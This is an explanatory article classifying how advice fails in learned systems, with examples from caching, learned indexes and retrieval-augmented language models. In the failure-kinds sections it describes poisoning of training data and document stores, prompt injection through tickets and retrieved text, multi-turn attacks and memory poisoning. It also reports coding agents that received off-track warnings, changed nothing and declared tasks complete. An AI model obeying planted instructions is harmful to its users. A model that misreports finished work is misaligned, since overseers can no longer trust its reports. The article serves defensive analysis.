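# How advice fails in learned systems: stale, biased, poisoned, manipulated and adaptive advice

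## What is advice in a learned pipeline, and when has it failed?

Many computer systems use a trained model's output to decide what to do. A database looks for a record near the position a model predicts, and a chatbot answers a question from pages a search engine has just returned. Such an output is *advice*: a number, ranking, document or recommendation that another component may use in a decision but cannot verify at that moment. If the component could check the output before acting, it could discard the bad cases, which would remove most of the difficulty.

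The *adviser* is the model, data store, tool or party that supplies the advice. The *consumer* is the algorithm, model or agent that receives the advice and makes the decision. The *trust rule* determines how far the consumer follows the advice. A programmer may write this rule as a threshold, or it may exist only implicitly in a language model's weights. The *fallback* is what the consumer does when it ignores the advice.

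Advice can go stale, be biased in its source's favour, come from an adviser that somebody corrupted in training, rely on false material that somebody planted in a document store, be manipulated at the moment of use, or change in response to the consumer's behaviour. These six categories are a working vocabulary drawn from research on algorithms with predictions, machine-learning security and document retrieval, not an established taxonomy. Sorting failures by cause first requires a way to tell that advice has failed.

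### Four systems that take advice

In *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017) proposed replacing the B-tree, a standard branching structure for finding database records by key, with a trained model. The model estimates the fraction of keys that are no larger than the one sought, and multiplying that fraction by the number of records gives an estimated position in the sorted array. If a million keys run consecutively from one million upwards, one multiplication and one addition find any record exactly. Real data are less regular, so the estimate is usually off and a local search around it finds the record. The fallback is an ordinary binary search of the whole array.

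A cache is a small, fast memory with room for *k* items. When it is full, it must evict an item to make room for a new one, and the best choice in hindsight is the item whose next request is furthest in the future. In *Competitive caching with machine learned advice*, Lykouris and Vassilvitskii (2018) gave the cache a model's predictions of when each item would next be requested. Their fallback is a classical randomised eviction method that uses no predictions.

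In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from retrieved documents. The adviser is the document store and its search function. Software adds the retrieved passages to the prompt, the text on which the model conditions its answer. The fallback is to answer from what the model learned in training. The trust rule is written down only if the prompt includes instructions on how to treat the documents.

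The adviser can also be another model. In *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026), a cheap language model carries out a task such as repairing software, and a separate controller decides when to consult a stronger, more expensive model. The controller can request advice before a step, when progress stalls, or just before the cheap model delivers its work. The stronger model returns a written assessment with recommended next steps, and the cheap model keeps control of the task.

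### The path of one piece of advice

In 2024 the United States Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a decision that had told courts for four decades to defer to federal agencies. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, cite the reversal as an example of legal knowledge that changed. A lawyer might now ask a RAG assistant how courts treat an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. In this example, the source of the advice is a memo that a law firm wrote in 2019, when it was correct. The memo is stored with or without its date. Engineers have trained a search model to recognize a good match, using passages that answered earlier questions. It ranks the memo above a newer note because the memo's wording is closer to the question. The software then combines the lawyer's question, the memo and any instructions from the operator into the language model's input. The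 model's decision is its answer, and the outcome is what happens when the lawyer relies on it.

The path can continue into a feedback stage. If the firm saves the answer in the same store, the assistant may later retrieve it as a document. If engineers train the next search model on the logs, the lawyer's apparent satisfaction counts in the memo's favour. Something can go wrong at any stage, but the consumer receives only the assembled input. The memo's provenance, meaning the record of where it came from, when, and through whose hands, reaches the model only if somebody attached it earlier. A learned index has a shorter path, with no document search and no prompt.

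### Wrong, followed, harmful

Whether the advice was wrong, whether the consumer followed it, and whether the result was worse than the fallback would have given are separate questions, even in the simplest of the four systems, the learned index. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii describe a search that starts at the index's guess, moves outwards in doubling steps until it has bracketed the key, and then narrows down. It takes at most about 2 log₂ ε probes, where ε is the distance between the guess and the true position. In an array of a million records, a search that follows a guess 16 positions off needs about 8 probes, while a full binary search needs about 20. By this bound, following the guess could take more probes than a full binary search only when the guess is off by more than roughly a thousand positions. The search method also matters. *Lower Bounds for the Algorithmic Complexity of Learned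 Indexes* (2026) points out that a binary search over a fixed window must allow for the worst error anywhere in the index, so a near-perfect guess for one key doesn't make that key's lookup any faster.

In caching, by contrast, Lykouris and Vassilvitskii prove that blindly following predictions can do very badly even when their average error is low. Suppose a cache has two slots and holds items A and B. The predictor forecasts that A will be requested again immediately, but it never is. Requests instead alternate between B and C, and the predictor times every one of them correctly. A cache that always evicts the item with the most distant predicted request never drops A, so it has to swap B and C in and out of the other slot. It misses every request, even though only one forecast among thousands was wrong.

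The accuracy of the advice is therefore a poor guide to the damage it does. What one needs is a comparison on the same cases, with the advice and without it. Ahmed and colleagues make this comparison for outdated documents, and their formula serves for advice of any kind. Let *E* be the set of questions that the consumer answers correctly unaided. The *flip rate* is the share of these that it gets wrong once it has the advice:

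$$P = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(q_i, d_i) \neq y_i^*\right]$$

Here $q_i$ is the question, $d_i$ the advice, $\hat{y}$ the consumer's answer and $y_i^*$ the right answer; the bracket is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly without advice. With advice, 18 of those 120 answers become wrong and 30 of the other 80 become right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 66%, but accuracy alone doesn't show the 18 new errors, which give a flip rate of 18/120, or 15%.

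A low flip rate is not necessarily good, because a consumer that ignores every document will score zero. Ahmed and colleagues therefore also gave their models matched documents that were up to date. Language models also vary from run to run, so a few answers would flip on a second attempt even without any advice.

### Honest advice that does harm

The flip rate can be substantial even when nobody has tampered with anything. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, trained small advisers to help language models (the executors) whose weights stayed fixed. One test used BIRD, a benchmark in which a model turns plain-English questions into SQL, the standard database query language. For the training questions, a "teacher" procedure with access to the correct queries and the executor's past attempts worked out what advice would have helped. The adviser then learned to produce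 such advice from only the question and a short hint. It selects a general strategy and some specific directives from a fixed list of 63, and software appends these to the prompt as guidance that the executor can ignore.

The advice often works. When asked how many badges users obtained in 2011, the executor without advice used a date function that the database does not support. A directive to use compatible date functions led it to write a query that ran. Over 1,074 test questions, accuracy rose from 40.04% to 43.11%, but 72 answers went from right to wrong. The percentages correspond to about 430 correct answers without advice and 463 with it, so about 105 answers must have gone from wrong to right, and the flip rate is about 17%.

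When Koyluoglu had a model diagnose the 72 cases, the main pattern was over-application. For example, the executor added a join (a step that combines two tables) that duplicated rows, or changed the correct value CA to California. The cases don't show whether the adviser was at fault for selecting the directive or the executor for applying it. The directives themselves were mostly sound, since only four of the 63 did more harm than good overall. A clearer example comes from a shopping test in the same study, where an agent was told to verify that a product was of the requested type. This advice is hard to fault, but it lowered the score by 1.85 points because the agent began rejecting products and searching again.

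The effect of the advice also varied with question difficulty, which the average doesn't show. Accuracy rose by 5.19 points on questions that BIRD labels simple and by 0.93 on moderate ones, but fell by 4.21 on the most challenging ones, where the fallback was the better choice. This is probably partly because the adviser isn't given the layout of the database and has to infer from the question which tables and columns matter.

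The 17% probably overstates what the advice itself broke. Koyluoglu ran each condition only once, and the executor's results vary between runs. Choosing the strategy that had succeeded on each question during data collection implied a gain of 20.11 points, but rerunning those strategies gained only 11.27. Some of the 72 answers would presumably have flipped without the advice, but the study did not repeat the unaided run to measure how many.

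### Good advice that goes unused

Sowietzki and colleagues met the opposite problem, in which the executor received advice but did not act on it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, their cheap model succeeded in 18% of runs alone and the strong model in 62%. When their controller, ARIA, timed the consultations, the cheap model reached 48%. A language model classified the remaining failures and judged that not acting on the adviser's input was the main fault in 58% of them, or about 45 of the 78 failed runs.

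Better timing seems to have made this failure more common. When the researchers placed consultations at random, at a similar rate per run, unused advice was the main fault in only 16% of failures, or fewer than 20 runs. This may be partly because ARIA consulted heavily just before delivery, when the executor ignored advice most often. On a customer-service benchmark, however, the rate of ignored advice stayed below 7% throughout.

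These labels deserve some caution because the classifying model belonged to the same family as the adviser, and a human check of ten ARIA failures agreed with it on only seven. The check did support the central finding. In every checked run where the last consultation had flagged the work as off track, the executor received the relevant guidance, changed nothing and declared the task complete. Nobody has shown that acting on the guidance would have made those runs succeed. ARIA's controller addresses only when to ask for advice, which is a separate problem from getting the consumer to use it.

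A flip rate never captures the loss from unused advice, because the consumer produces about the same result as its fallback would have, with the added overhead of consulting the advice. Measuring that loss requires comparing the consumer's result with the best it could have achieved.

### Consistency, robustness and smoothness

Theorists make that comparison routinely, and the phrase "untrusted advice" comes from their work. Earlier research on online algorithms, which must decide before they see the whole input, studied how much a few bits of perfect information about the future would help. In *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice*, Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues (2019) objected that such advice is closer to "fiat" than to "recommendation". In their example, a banker urges a client to put a whole account into one company's shares, and a prudent client listens but does not stake everything.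 They proposed judging an algorithm by two numbers, its performance when the advice is correct and its performance when an adversary has chosen the advice to do the most damage. *Rényi-Ulam Games and Online Computation with Imperfect Advice* (2023) describes the model as combining the older work on advice with the newer work on predictions. Angelopoulos and colleagues mention that advice can be wrong because of transmission errors or facts that no adviser could know exactly, as well as malicious sources, and the worst-case number covers all three.

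The two numbers correspond to what most of the field calls consistency and robustness. Write *x* for the truth, *y* for the advice about it, ALG(*x*, *y*) for the cost the consumer incurs, and OPT(*x*) for the lowest cost possible with full hindsight. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, define both in this notation. *Consistency* is how close the consumer comes to the best possible result when the advice is perfect:

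$$c = \sup_{x} \frac{\mathrm{ALG}(x, x)}{\mathrm{OPT}(x)}$$

*Robustness* is the worst result the consumer can suffer, however bad the advice:

$$r = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\mathrm{ALG}(x, y)}{\mathrm{OPT}(x)}$$

The symbol sup means the worst case over everything written beneath it, and lower numbers are better. In the standard example, a skier can rent for 1 a day or buy for 10, without knowing how long the season will last. A skier who always follows the forecast has a consistency of 1, which is ideal. But if the forecast is for a short season and the skier ends up renting for 500 days, the total is 500, when buying at the start would have cost 10. The season could be longer still, so *r* has no limit. Another skier ignores forecasts, rents for nine days and buys on the tenth. In the worst case, that skier pays 19 instead of 10, so *c* and *r* are both 1.9. Strategies between these extremes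 trade *c* off against *r*.

*Smoothness* describes how performance degrades as the error of the advice grows. In the survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) express it as a bound by some function *f* that never decreases as the error η increases:

$$\frac{\mathrm{ALG}(x, y)}{\mathrm{OPT}(x)} \le f(\eta(x, y))$$

They caution that this is no substitute for robustness, because *f* may rise without limit. Conversely, a robust algorithm can still be what Benomar and Perchet call brittle, meaning that an arbitrarily small error can push it to its worst-case bound. Real predictions are rarely perfect, so a brittle algorithm's consistency is of little use in practice.

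The caching method of Lykouris and Vassilvitskii has all three properties, which appear in a single bound. The ratio of its cache misses to the optimum is at most 2 + O(min(√(η/OPT), log *k*)), where O hides a constant factor. With perfect predictions the ratio is at most 2. As the error grows, the bound rises with the square root of the error until the log *k* term caps it, however bad the predictions become. The paper uses "robust" for the property now called smoothness, and "competitive" for the cap.

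None of this automatically applies to a language model reading a memo, because the definitions need a cost, an optimum and a measure of error, and free text has no canonical measure of error, as Zhao and colleagues observe. The flip rate is easier to obtain for language models, because it requires only questions with known answers and two runs of the same model. But it is an average over the questions chosen for the test, and it does not bound the harm that worse advice could do.

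## What are the six kinds of failure, and how do they differ?

A flip rate can show that advice did harm, but not what was wrong with the advice. Suppose a coding agent working on a website needs a software package that resizes the photographs users upload, and it asks an adviser which one to install. The adviser is a language model that searches an index of documentation pages. It receives the agent's question and the issue ticket, which is the written request that started the work. It replies with the name of one package, the agent installs it, and the package is a bad choice. Six different faults could have caused the bad recommendation, and the right repair depends on which one did.

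### One recommendation, six faults

*Stale advice* was once sound but no longer applies when the consumer uses it. In the example, the package was a good choice when a developer wrote the page recommending it, but its maintainers have since abandoned it and nobody fixes its security holes. Advice is stale only if the same recommendation, given in reply to the same question, would have been right at some earlier date. A page that was wrong when it was written isn't stale, however old it is. A reply composed a second ago can be stale if the adviser based it on a page that is three years old.

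*Source-biased advice* errs in a consistent direction because of its source's interests, habits or data. Suppose the company that built the adviser also sells an image-resizing service, and the adviser recommends that service even where a free package would do the job better. A single recommendation of the paid service is weak evidence of bias, since the service might really suit this website. The errors must lean the same way over many questions. The bias can be unintentional, since the company's own manuals may make up a large part of the model's training data.

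*Training-poisoned advice* comes from an adviser whose training data or weights somebody has deliberately corrupted. For instance, an attacker may have planted documents that praise a malicious package among the web pages the company collected for training. The model would then tend to recommend the package even with an empty index and a harmless ticket. Source bias can also be in the weights, so a case counts as training poisoning only if somebody corrupted what the company meant to build. If a company deliberately trains its adviser to favour its own service, that is source bias, because the company got the adviser it wanted.

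*Retrieval-poisoned advice* relies on false or planted material in a store that the adviser searches when answering. The model is sound, but somebody has added a page to the documentation index that names the malicious package as the standard choice. A case passes the test if the advice would have been sound without that page and the page was either false from the start or put there to steer answers. An honest mistake by a documentation writer therefore qualifies, as does an old page, accurate when written, that somebody puts back in the index because it names a package they now control.

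Advice is *inference-manipulated* when a crafted input or message distorts it at the time of use, while the adviser and its stores are sound. In the example, a stranger filed the issue ticket and included text that steers the adviser towards the malicious package. A case belongs here if the same adviser, with the same index, would answer the agent's question soundly without the crafted text. A clumsy ticket that confuses the adviser does not count, because nobody crafted it to mislead.

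*Adaptive advice* contains errors that depend on what the consumer has done or on how it assigns trust. Suppose the website's list of installed packages is public, so the publisher of a malicious package can see which recommendations the agent accepts. After the agent passes over several packages with no recent release, the publisher changes its pages to announce a recent release. The test is whether the later errors would have been different if the agent had accepted different recommendations earlier. Errors that change over time for reasons unrelated to the agent aren't adaptive. The maintainers of the abandoned package would have left whatever the agent did, and a publisher might rewrite its pages every month regardless.

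Some wrong answers fit none of the six kinds. For example, a language model may recommend a software package that never existed. That answer was never right, it need not err in a consistent direction, and nobody caused it deliberately. Random errors like this are common in learned systems.

### Four questions that separate them

The table gives the answers that define each kind. Finding those answers after a real incident takes separate tests.

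| Kind | Where did the error enter? | Was the content ever sound? | Did anyone intend it? | Does it react to the consumer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | Between production and use, when the world changed | Yes | No | Not by itself |
| Source-biased | At the source, through its interests, habits or data | Not where the bias shows | Sometimes | Not by itself |
| Training-poisoned | In the adviser's training data or weights | No | Yes | Not by itself |
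| Retrieval-poisoned | In the store that the adviser searches | Usually not | Usually | Not by itself |
| Inference-manipulated | In an input or message at the time of use | No, though the adviser and its stores are | Yes | Not by itself |
| Adaptive | At any of these points | Depends on the point of entry | Not necessarily | Yes |

Some of these questions have precedents. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) groups risks by where they originate, with separate categories for input, inference, output and non-technical risks. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of AI risks that sorts causes by entity, intentionality and timing. Timing means before or after deployment, which is too coarse for the package example, because after deployment the adviser might recommend both an abandoned package and one that never worked. Asking whether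 the content was ever sound separates the two.

The last label in the table, "adaptive", describes how the error behaves, while the other five describe how or where it enters. "Adaptive" can therefore be combined with any of the other five. For example, the publisher who altered its pages reached the adviser through the documentation index, so that case is both retrieval-poisoned and adaptive. If the publisher had instead filed a new ticket after each refusal, the advice would be inference-manipulated and adaptive.

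Adaptive errors can arise without an opponent. A navigation service may correctly report that a road is empty, but the drivers who follow the report then fill the road. That advice is both stale and adaptive, because it was sound when the service issued it and the drivers' response made it wrong. Source bias can also become adaptive. Suppose the company retrains its adviser every month on the recommendations that agents accepted, and the agents usually accept whichever comes first. A slight preference for the company's service may then grow with each retraining, without anyone wanting it to.

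An investigator may find that errors depend on the consumer's behaviour before learning how they get into the advice. "Adaptive" is then a fair provisional label, although it doesn't specify the point of entry. The label is also a reason not to rely on old measurements, because a flip rate measured under one trust rule may not hold under another.

### Borderline cases

Real cases often pass more than one test. The first label is for the earliest point at which the advice stopped being sound, and later labels are for any further points. "Inference-manipulated" requires a sound adviser and sound stores only when it is the first label. As a later label, it means that a crafted input distorted the advice further.

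One disputed case is an instruction hidden in a document that the adviser retrieves. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), the consumer is a language model that classifies network traffic using similar past records. The study treats retrieval poisoning and prompt injection as separate attacks. In retrieval poisoning, the attacker plants records of hostile traffic labeled "benign". In prompt injection, the attacker appends an instruction that overrides the model's task to a document that the system has good reason to retrieve.

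Under the rule, both attacks are retrieval-poisoned, because the store was already unsound when the question arrived and nothing crafted came with it. From this classification, an engineer can tell to look in the store, but not which filter to use. Apurba and colleagues catch mislabelled records by checking whether a record resembles others with the same label. They note that an injected instruction gets past defences that rely on similarity, so they add a separate check of the text. A useful incident report would therefore also include whether the material made a false claim or gave an instruction.

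The rule applies to one piece of advice at a time, so the same text can produce different kinds of failure. If a ticket contains steering text, the first recommendation is inference-manipulated. If the team later adds its closed tickets to the documentation index, the adviser may retrieve that text for an unrelated question, and the new recommendation is then retrieval-poisoned. Text stored in an agent's memory can have a similar delayed effect. OWASP (2025), a non-profit foundation for software security, cites an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini as an example of poisoning that changed behaviour long after the initial interaction.

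The abandoned package can also become a mixed case. Suppose the documentation page was right in 2023 and the maintainers abandoned the package in 2025. In 2026 a stranger notices that coding agents still install it, and edits the page to announce that maintenance has resumed. The advice became stale when the maintainers left, and the false announcement makes it retrieval-poisoned as well. It is also adaptive, because the stranger chose this page after seeing what agents accepted.

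The order of the labels affects the repair. An engineer who finds the false announcement and restores the previous version of the page removes the attack, but the page still recommends an abandoned package.

### How existing schemes divide the same ground

The list of six is not a standard, and practitioners' existing schemes serve other purposes. Most start from an attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also known as AI 100-2, is the current taxonomy of attacks from the United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OWASP maintains two lists of risks, one for agents and one for applications that use language models. The latest edition of the language-model list is OWASP (2026). In the theoretical literature, Zhao and colleagues open their survey with three hypothetical failures in a cloud service.

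The next table shows the nearest entry in each scheme. The matches are approximate because none of the schemes was designed to answer the four questions above. The headings for the two OWASP lists come from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, and OWASP's own description of its agent list.

| Kind | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | OWASP, language models | OWASP, agents | Zhao and colleagues |
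|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | Out of scope | No heading of its own | No heading of its own | Autoscaler and query planner |
| Source-biased | Out of scope if honest | Misinformation | No heading of its own | No scenario |
| Training-poisoned | Data, model, backdoor and targeted poisoning | Data and model poisoning; supply chain | Agentic supply chain | No scenario |
| Retrieval-poisoned | Indirect prompt injection | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Memory and context poisoning | No scenario |
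| Inference-manipulated | Evasion; direct and indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection | Goal hijack; insecure communication between agents | No scenario, but the text discusses manipulated inputs |
| Adaptive | A technique, not a class | No heading of its own | No heading of its own | No scenario, but the text discusses feedback |

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They explicitly exclude flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary, so the taxonomy doesn't cover honest bias or ordinary staleness. That limit is reasonable for a work on attacks, but a team that used the taxonomy as a complete checklist for advice could check every entry and still install the abandoned package.

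The NIST taxonomy also classifies the poisoning of a RAG system's documents differently, as a technique of indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants text in a resource that the model will read. The planted documentation page and the stranger's ticket would both fall into that category, because the harmful text doesn't come from the user in either case. The list of six kinds separates them because they need different repairs. Cleaning the index removes the page but does nothing about the next ticket.

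The NIST report treats adaptation much as the list of six failures does, as a property that an attack can have, and doesn't give adaptive attacks a class of their own. It describes Crescendo, one way of carrying out a prompting attack, as adaptive because it proceeds over several turns of conversation and begins with apparently harmless requests.

MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Like NIST's taxonomy, it starts from the attacker, and OWASP maps its 2026 list to both. A catalogue of attacks could include ways to exploit an abandoned package, but it has no natural entry for a package that has merely stopped working, because no attacker is involved.

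OWASP's language-model list is wider. Its entry *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* names hallucination, meaning plausible but invented content, as a major cause of false output, and also mentions biases from training data. This security list therefore covers honest bias, although under the same heading as random error. Neither OWASP list has a heading for staleness. Misinformation is the closest match, since an outdated recommendation is also false information that looks credible.

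Security practitioners seem to worry more about attacks than about unintended errors. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in 2026 practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third time, although relatively few recorded incidents involve it. Misinformation rose only from ninth place to seventh. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a commentary from a security vendor, reports that misinformation ranked far higher in the incident record than in the community vote. However, incident counts are an imperfect guide to risk because one successful attack may do more damage than many wrong answers.

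Some entries on the OWASP lists describe something other than a fault in the advice. One of the agent risks is that false signals spread through automated pipelines, which happens after an error has entered and could start with any of the six kinds of failure. Another entry covers polished explanations that persuade human operators to approve harmful actions. In that case the consumer of the advice is a person, and the weakness is partly in the trust rule.

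*LLM08:2025 ベクトルとエンベディングの脆弱性 (Vector and Embedding Weaknesses)*, a Japanese translation of a 2025 OWASP entry, gives an example that fits none of the six kinds, because nothing was wrong with the retrieved material. With retrieval added, an assistant tells a user to repay student loans quickly and cut unnecessary spending. The answer is factually correct but less useful because it lacks empathy. The case resembles that of the shopping agent that did worse after it received the sensible instruction to verify product types.

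The dependability taxonomy of Avizienis and co-authors is broader than an attack taxonomy because it can also cover faults that nobody intended. Apurba and colleagues summarise it as placing security threats within the wider subject of dependable systems, with integrity, availability and confidentiality as the core security attributes. These attributes don't separate the six kinds of failure, because they concern what a failure damages. Whether the agent's package is abandoned or malicious, integrity suffers first, meaning that the agent acts on wrong information.

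None of the three scenarios in the survey by Zhao and colleagues involves an attacker. Two are cases of stale advice. In one, an autoscaler (software that adds and removes servers as demand changes) has learned from earlier traffic and keeps too many servers running after the workload changes. In the other, a database's query planner joins tables in an inefficient order because a reorganisation of the database has invalidated its estimate of how many records a step will return. A scheduler further down the line cannot identify the source of the delay. In the third scenario, a cache's eviction policy does well on average but receives requests unlike those in its evaluation. Nothing suggests that the policy was ever sound for such requests or that anyone tampered with it, so this failure fits none of the six kinds.

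The survey's scenarios show that guarantees for a single algorithm usually leave out the resources needed to make predictions, the difficulty of observing their quality, and the effects of one component on another. Its discussion of prediction quality leads to adaptive advice. In admission, pricing, recommendation and routing, the consumer's decisions can change the data that engineers later use to train the predictor. In auctions and similar settings, a participant who understands the predictor may manipulate its inputs. The size of the error then depends on how participants respond to one another, so an analysis can no longer treat it as a fixed property of the predictor. Zhao and colleagues list such errors among the field's open problems.

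## How does advice go stale?

Advice goes stale when something relevant changes after the adviser produced it or after the data behind it was collected. Sometimes the world changes while a trained model stays the same, as when a database gains new records but an estimator still reflects the old ones. Sometimes a newer document supersedes an older one that remains in the store. A measurement can also arrive late, by which time a server reported as idle is already busy.

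Age alone is a poor test of whether advice is stale. Just before the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 30-year-old memo stating the *Chevron* rule could still have been right, while one written a week before the ruling was wrong within days. The relevant test is whether the question falls within the period in which the advice applies. A document's date gives, at best, the start of that period. The end depends on an event outside the document, which leaves the text unchanged.

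### A fixed model in a changing world

Language models can give stale advice even when they aren't given documents. Ahmed and colleagues asked 12 models about medical recommendations that had changed. When the change was years old, every model answered at least 88% of the questions correctly. When the change came near the end of the model's training or later, accuracy ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5-7B to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. The questions about older and newer changes were different, so difficulty may explain part of the gap.

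Databases allow cleaner measurements because the right answer can always be counted. A learned estimator gives the query planner a predicted cardinality for each step, which is the number of records the step will return. Engineers usually update the estimator only at intervals, but *ALECE* (2023), which proposes such an estimator, points out that the planner still needs accurate estimates between updates.

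*Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?* (2020) compared five learned estimators with three conventional database systems after adding 20% new records to each dataset. Each estimator's old model answered queries until its update finished. If new data arrive every 100 minutes and an update takes 75, the old model answers three-quarters of the queries. Many learned estimators could not keep up with the new data, while the conventional systems refreshed their simple statistics quickly.

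A fast update didn't guarantee accuracy either. On the largest dataset, the learned estimator DeepDB finished its update in time, but its large errors were about 100 times those of a commercial database because it had kept its old assumptions about how the columns were related. This was a severe test, because the researchers gave the new records the strongest possible correlations between columns. *Cardinality Estimation in DBMS* (2021) used a more natural split, training on records from before 2014 and then inserting the later ones. DeepDB again adapted poorly. The paper concluded that some estimators trained directly on the data could keep up, but that those trained on past queries were impractical for changing databases.

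More accurate estimates do not always make a database faster. Liu, Capol and colleagues (2026), in *SWatcher+*, simulated 60 days of updates and ran 3,000 queries of each type along the way. For one type, the running times in seconds were:

| Policy | Running queries | Refreshing and other overhead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never refresh | 1,088 | 5 | 1,093 |
| Refresh every 30 days | 1,035 | 44 | 1,079 |
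| Refresh every 20 days | 1,043 | 83 | 1,126 |
| Refresh every 10 days | 1,014 | 178 | 1,192 |
| Correct selected estimates (SWatcher+) | 986 | 31 | 1,017 |

Refreshing every ten days made the queries faster than any other schedule did, but the total time, including the refreshes, was worse than with no refresh at all. SWatcher+ tracks only the estimates whose errors would lead to a worse plan, and corrects them without waiting for retraining. It beat the best periodic schedule on 14 of 16 query types.

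Most errors in this test hardly mattered. When the researchers gave the planner exact counts for single tables, about 10% of the queries became substantially faster and about 5% became slower. The planner still made wrong assumptions about joins, and in some queries the errors in the counts had presumably cancelled these out.

### How often to refresh

A simple calculation shows how to balance the cost of errors against the cost of refreshing. Suppose an estimator's squared error is zero just after a refresh and then grows by *q* a day. Each unit of squared error costs one unit of money a day, and each refresh costs *c*. With a refresh every *T* days, the squared error rises from 0 to *qT*, so it averages *qT*/2. The average daily cost is

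$$C(T) = \frac{qT}{2} + \frac{c}{T}$$

The daily cost is lowest when its derivative, *q*/2 − *c*/*T*², equals zero, which gives *T* = √(2*c*/*q*). For *q* = 2 and *c* = 100, the best interval is 10 days and the cost is 20 a day. Refreshing every 5 days or every 20 days would cost 25 a day, so a rough estimate is good enough. Leaving out *c*, as the autoscaler's objective does in Zhao and colleagues' scenario, would make the best interval zero.

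Squared error grows linearly with time if the true value wanders at random, but with the square of time if the value moves steadily in one direction. In the second case, with the same squared error of 2 after one day, the best interval is only about 4.2 days. The formula also assumes that a refresh is instantaneous and removes all error, and that squared error measures the harm. The database experiments contradict each of these assumptions, so the result is a starting point for tests on the real system.

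Some data change in steps. *Data-Agnostic Cardinality Learning from Imperfect Workloads* (2025) reports that user data in the observed production databases typically stay the same throughout a week, so the researchers retrain their estimator weekly.

### When a newer document exists

An outdated document can make a model abandon an answer it already has right. Ahmed and colleagues measured this with 317 verified reversals, cases in which official sources show that one answer replaced another. The reversals cover medicine (87), law (100), software (60) and platform policy (70). For example, routine beta-blockers were once standard after a heart attack that left the heart pumping normally, but medical authorities have since withdrawn or narrowed that advice. The researchers call the failure "stale-document poisoning", although it is retrieval poisoning only if somebody plants the old document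 on purpose.

For each reversal, the researchers prepared one document with the old answer and a matching one with the current answer. Under a neutral heading, the outdated document led Llama-3.1-8B to give wrong answers to 30% of the medical questions it had answered correctly without a document. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 37%. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document over prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

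With that instruction, flip rates across four open models and the four fields ranged from 17% (Llama-3.1-70B in software) to 91% (the same model in medicine). Greater ability did not prevent flips. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in every field correctly without documents, but a single outdated document flipped 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It also flipped 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though those three samples are too small to give more than a rough rate.

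Ignoring all documents would be a poor remedy. When given the current document, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 35 of the 36 medical questions it had answered wrongly without one, and it still answered all 51 of the others correctly. The outdated documents made it answer 39 of those 51 wrongly. If outdated documents turned up at random, retrieval would lower this model's accuracy on these questions only if more than about 47% of the documents were outdated. That figure applies only to questions whose answers have changed.

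The next experiment tested whether models take dates into account. Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals for which official sources state when the old advice stopped applying. Each model saw the same old document, question and answer options twice, once with the question dated while the advice was valid and once with it dated after the advice was replaced. The table shows how often the model gave the old answer at the earlier date, minus how often it did so at the later date. A model that always switches correctly scores 1.

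| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The large models switched almost perfectly once the prompt stated when the advice stopped applying, while the small ones remained unreliable. Two dates don't show whether a guideline was replaced between them, so a model given dates alone can switch only if it already knows of the reversal. When the prompt gives the end date, the model just has to compare two dates. The low scores with dates alone therefore don't necessarily reflect poor reasoning about time.

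To examine how the date affects the large models internally, the researchers copied a model's representation of the question's date from the prompt where the advice was valid to the one where it was outdated. This moved the model's preference back towards the old answer. Some of the components involved also took part in ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers.

A system can also try to keep outdated documents from reaching the model. Ahmed and colleagues built a re-ranker, which reorders search results before the model sees them. It weights recency and similarity to the question equally, and adds a small bonus for wording about one document superseding another. With accurate dates, it reduced the share of poisoned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points across two models in medicine and law, but more than half the answers were still poisoned. For GPT-4o in medicine, the share fell from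 62.1% to 52.9%. Without dates, the gains were small, and one of the four comparisons was slightly worse. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document.

The researchers acknowledge that the internal experiments cover only 20 cases per model, with fixed answer options, and that the results may not carry over to free text or deployed systems. An automatic judge graded the free-text answers in the flip-rate tests, and it agreed with human labels on 92.5% of a sample of 200. The test documents were very short, with little more than a year and a recommendation. A real guideline contains reasons and context that could make it more or less persuasive.

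### Outdated memories

An agent's memory can contain both the old and new versions of a fact. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on sets of four numbered statements, after telling them that higher numbers replace lower ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the latest fact appeared with three unrelated statements. Replacing one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact cut accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. All 50 errors repeated the obsolete version.

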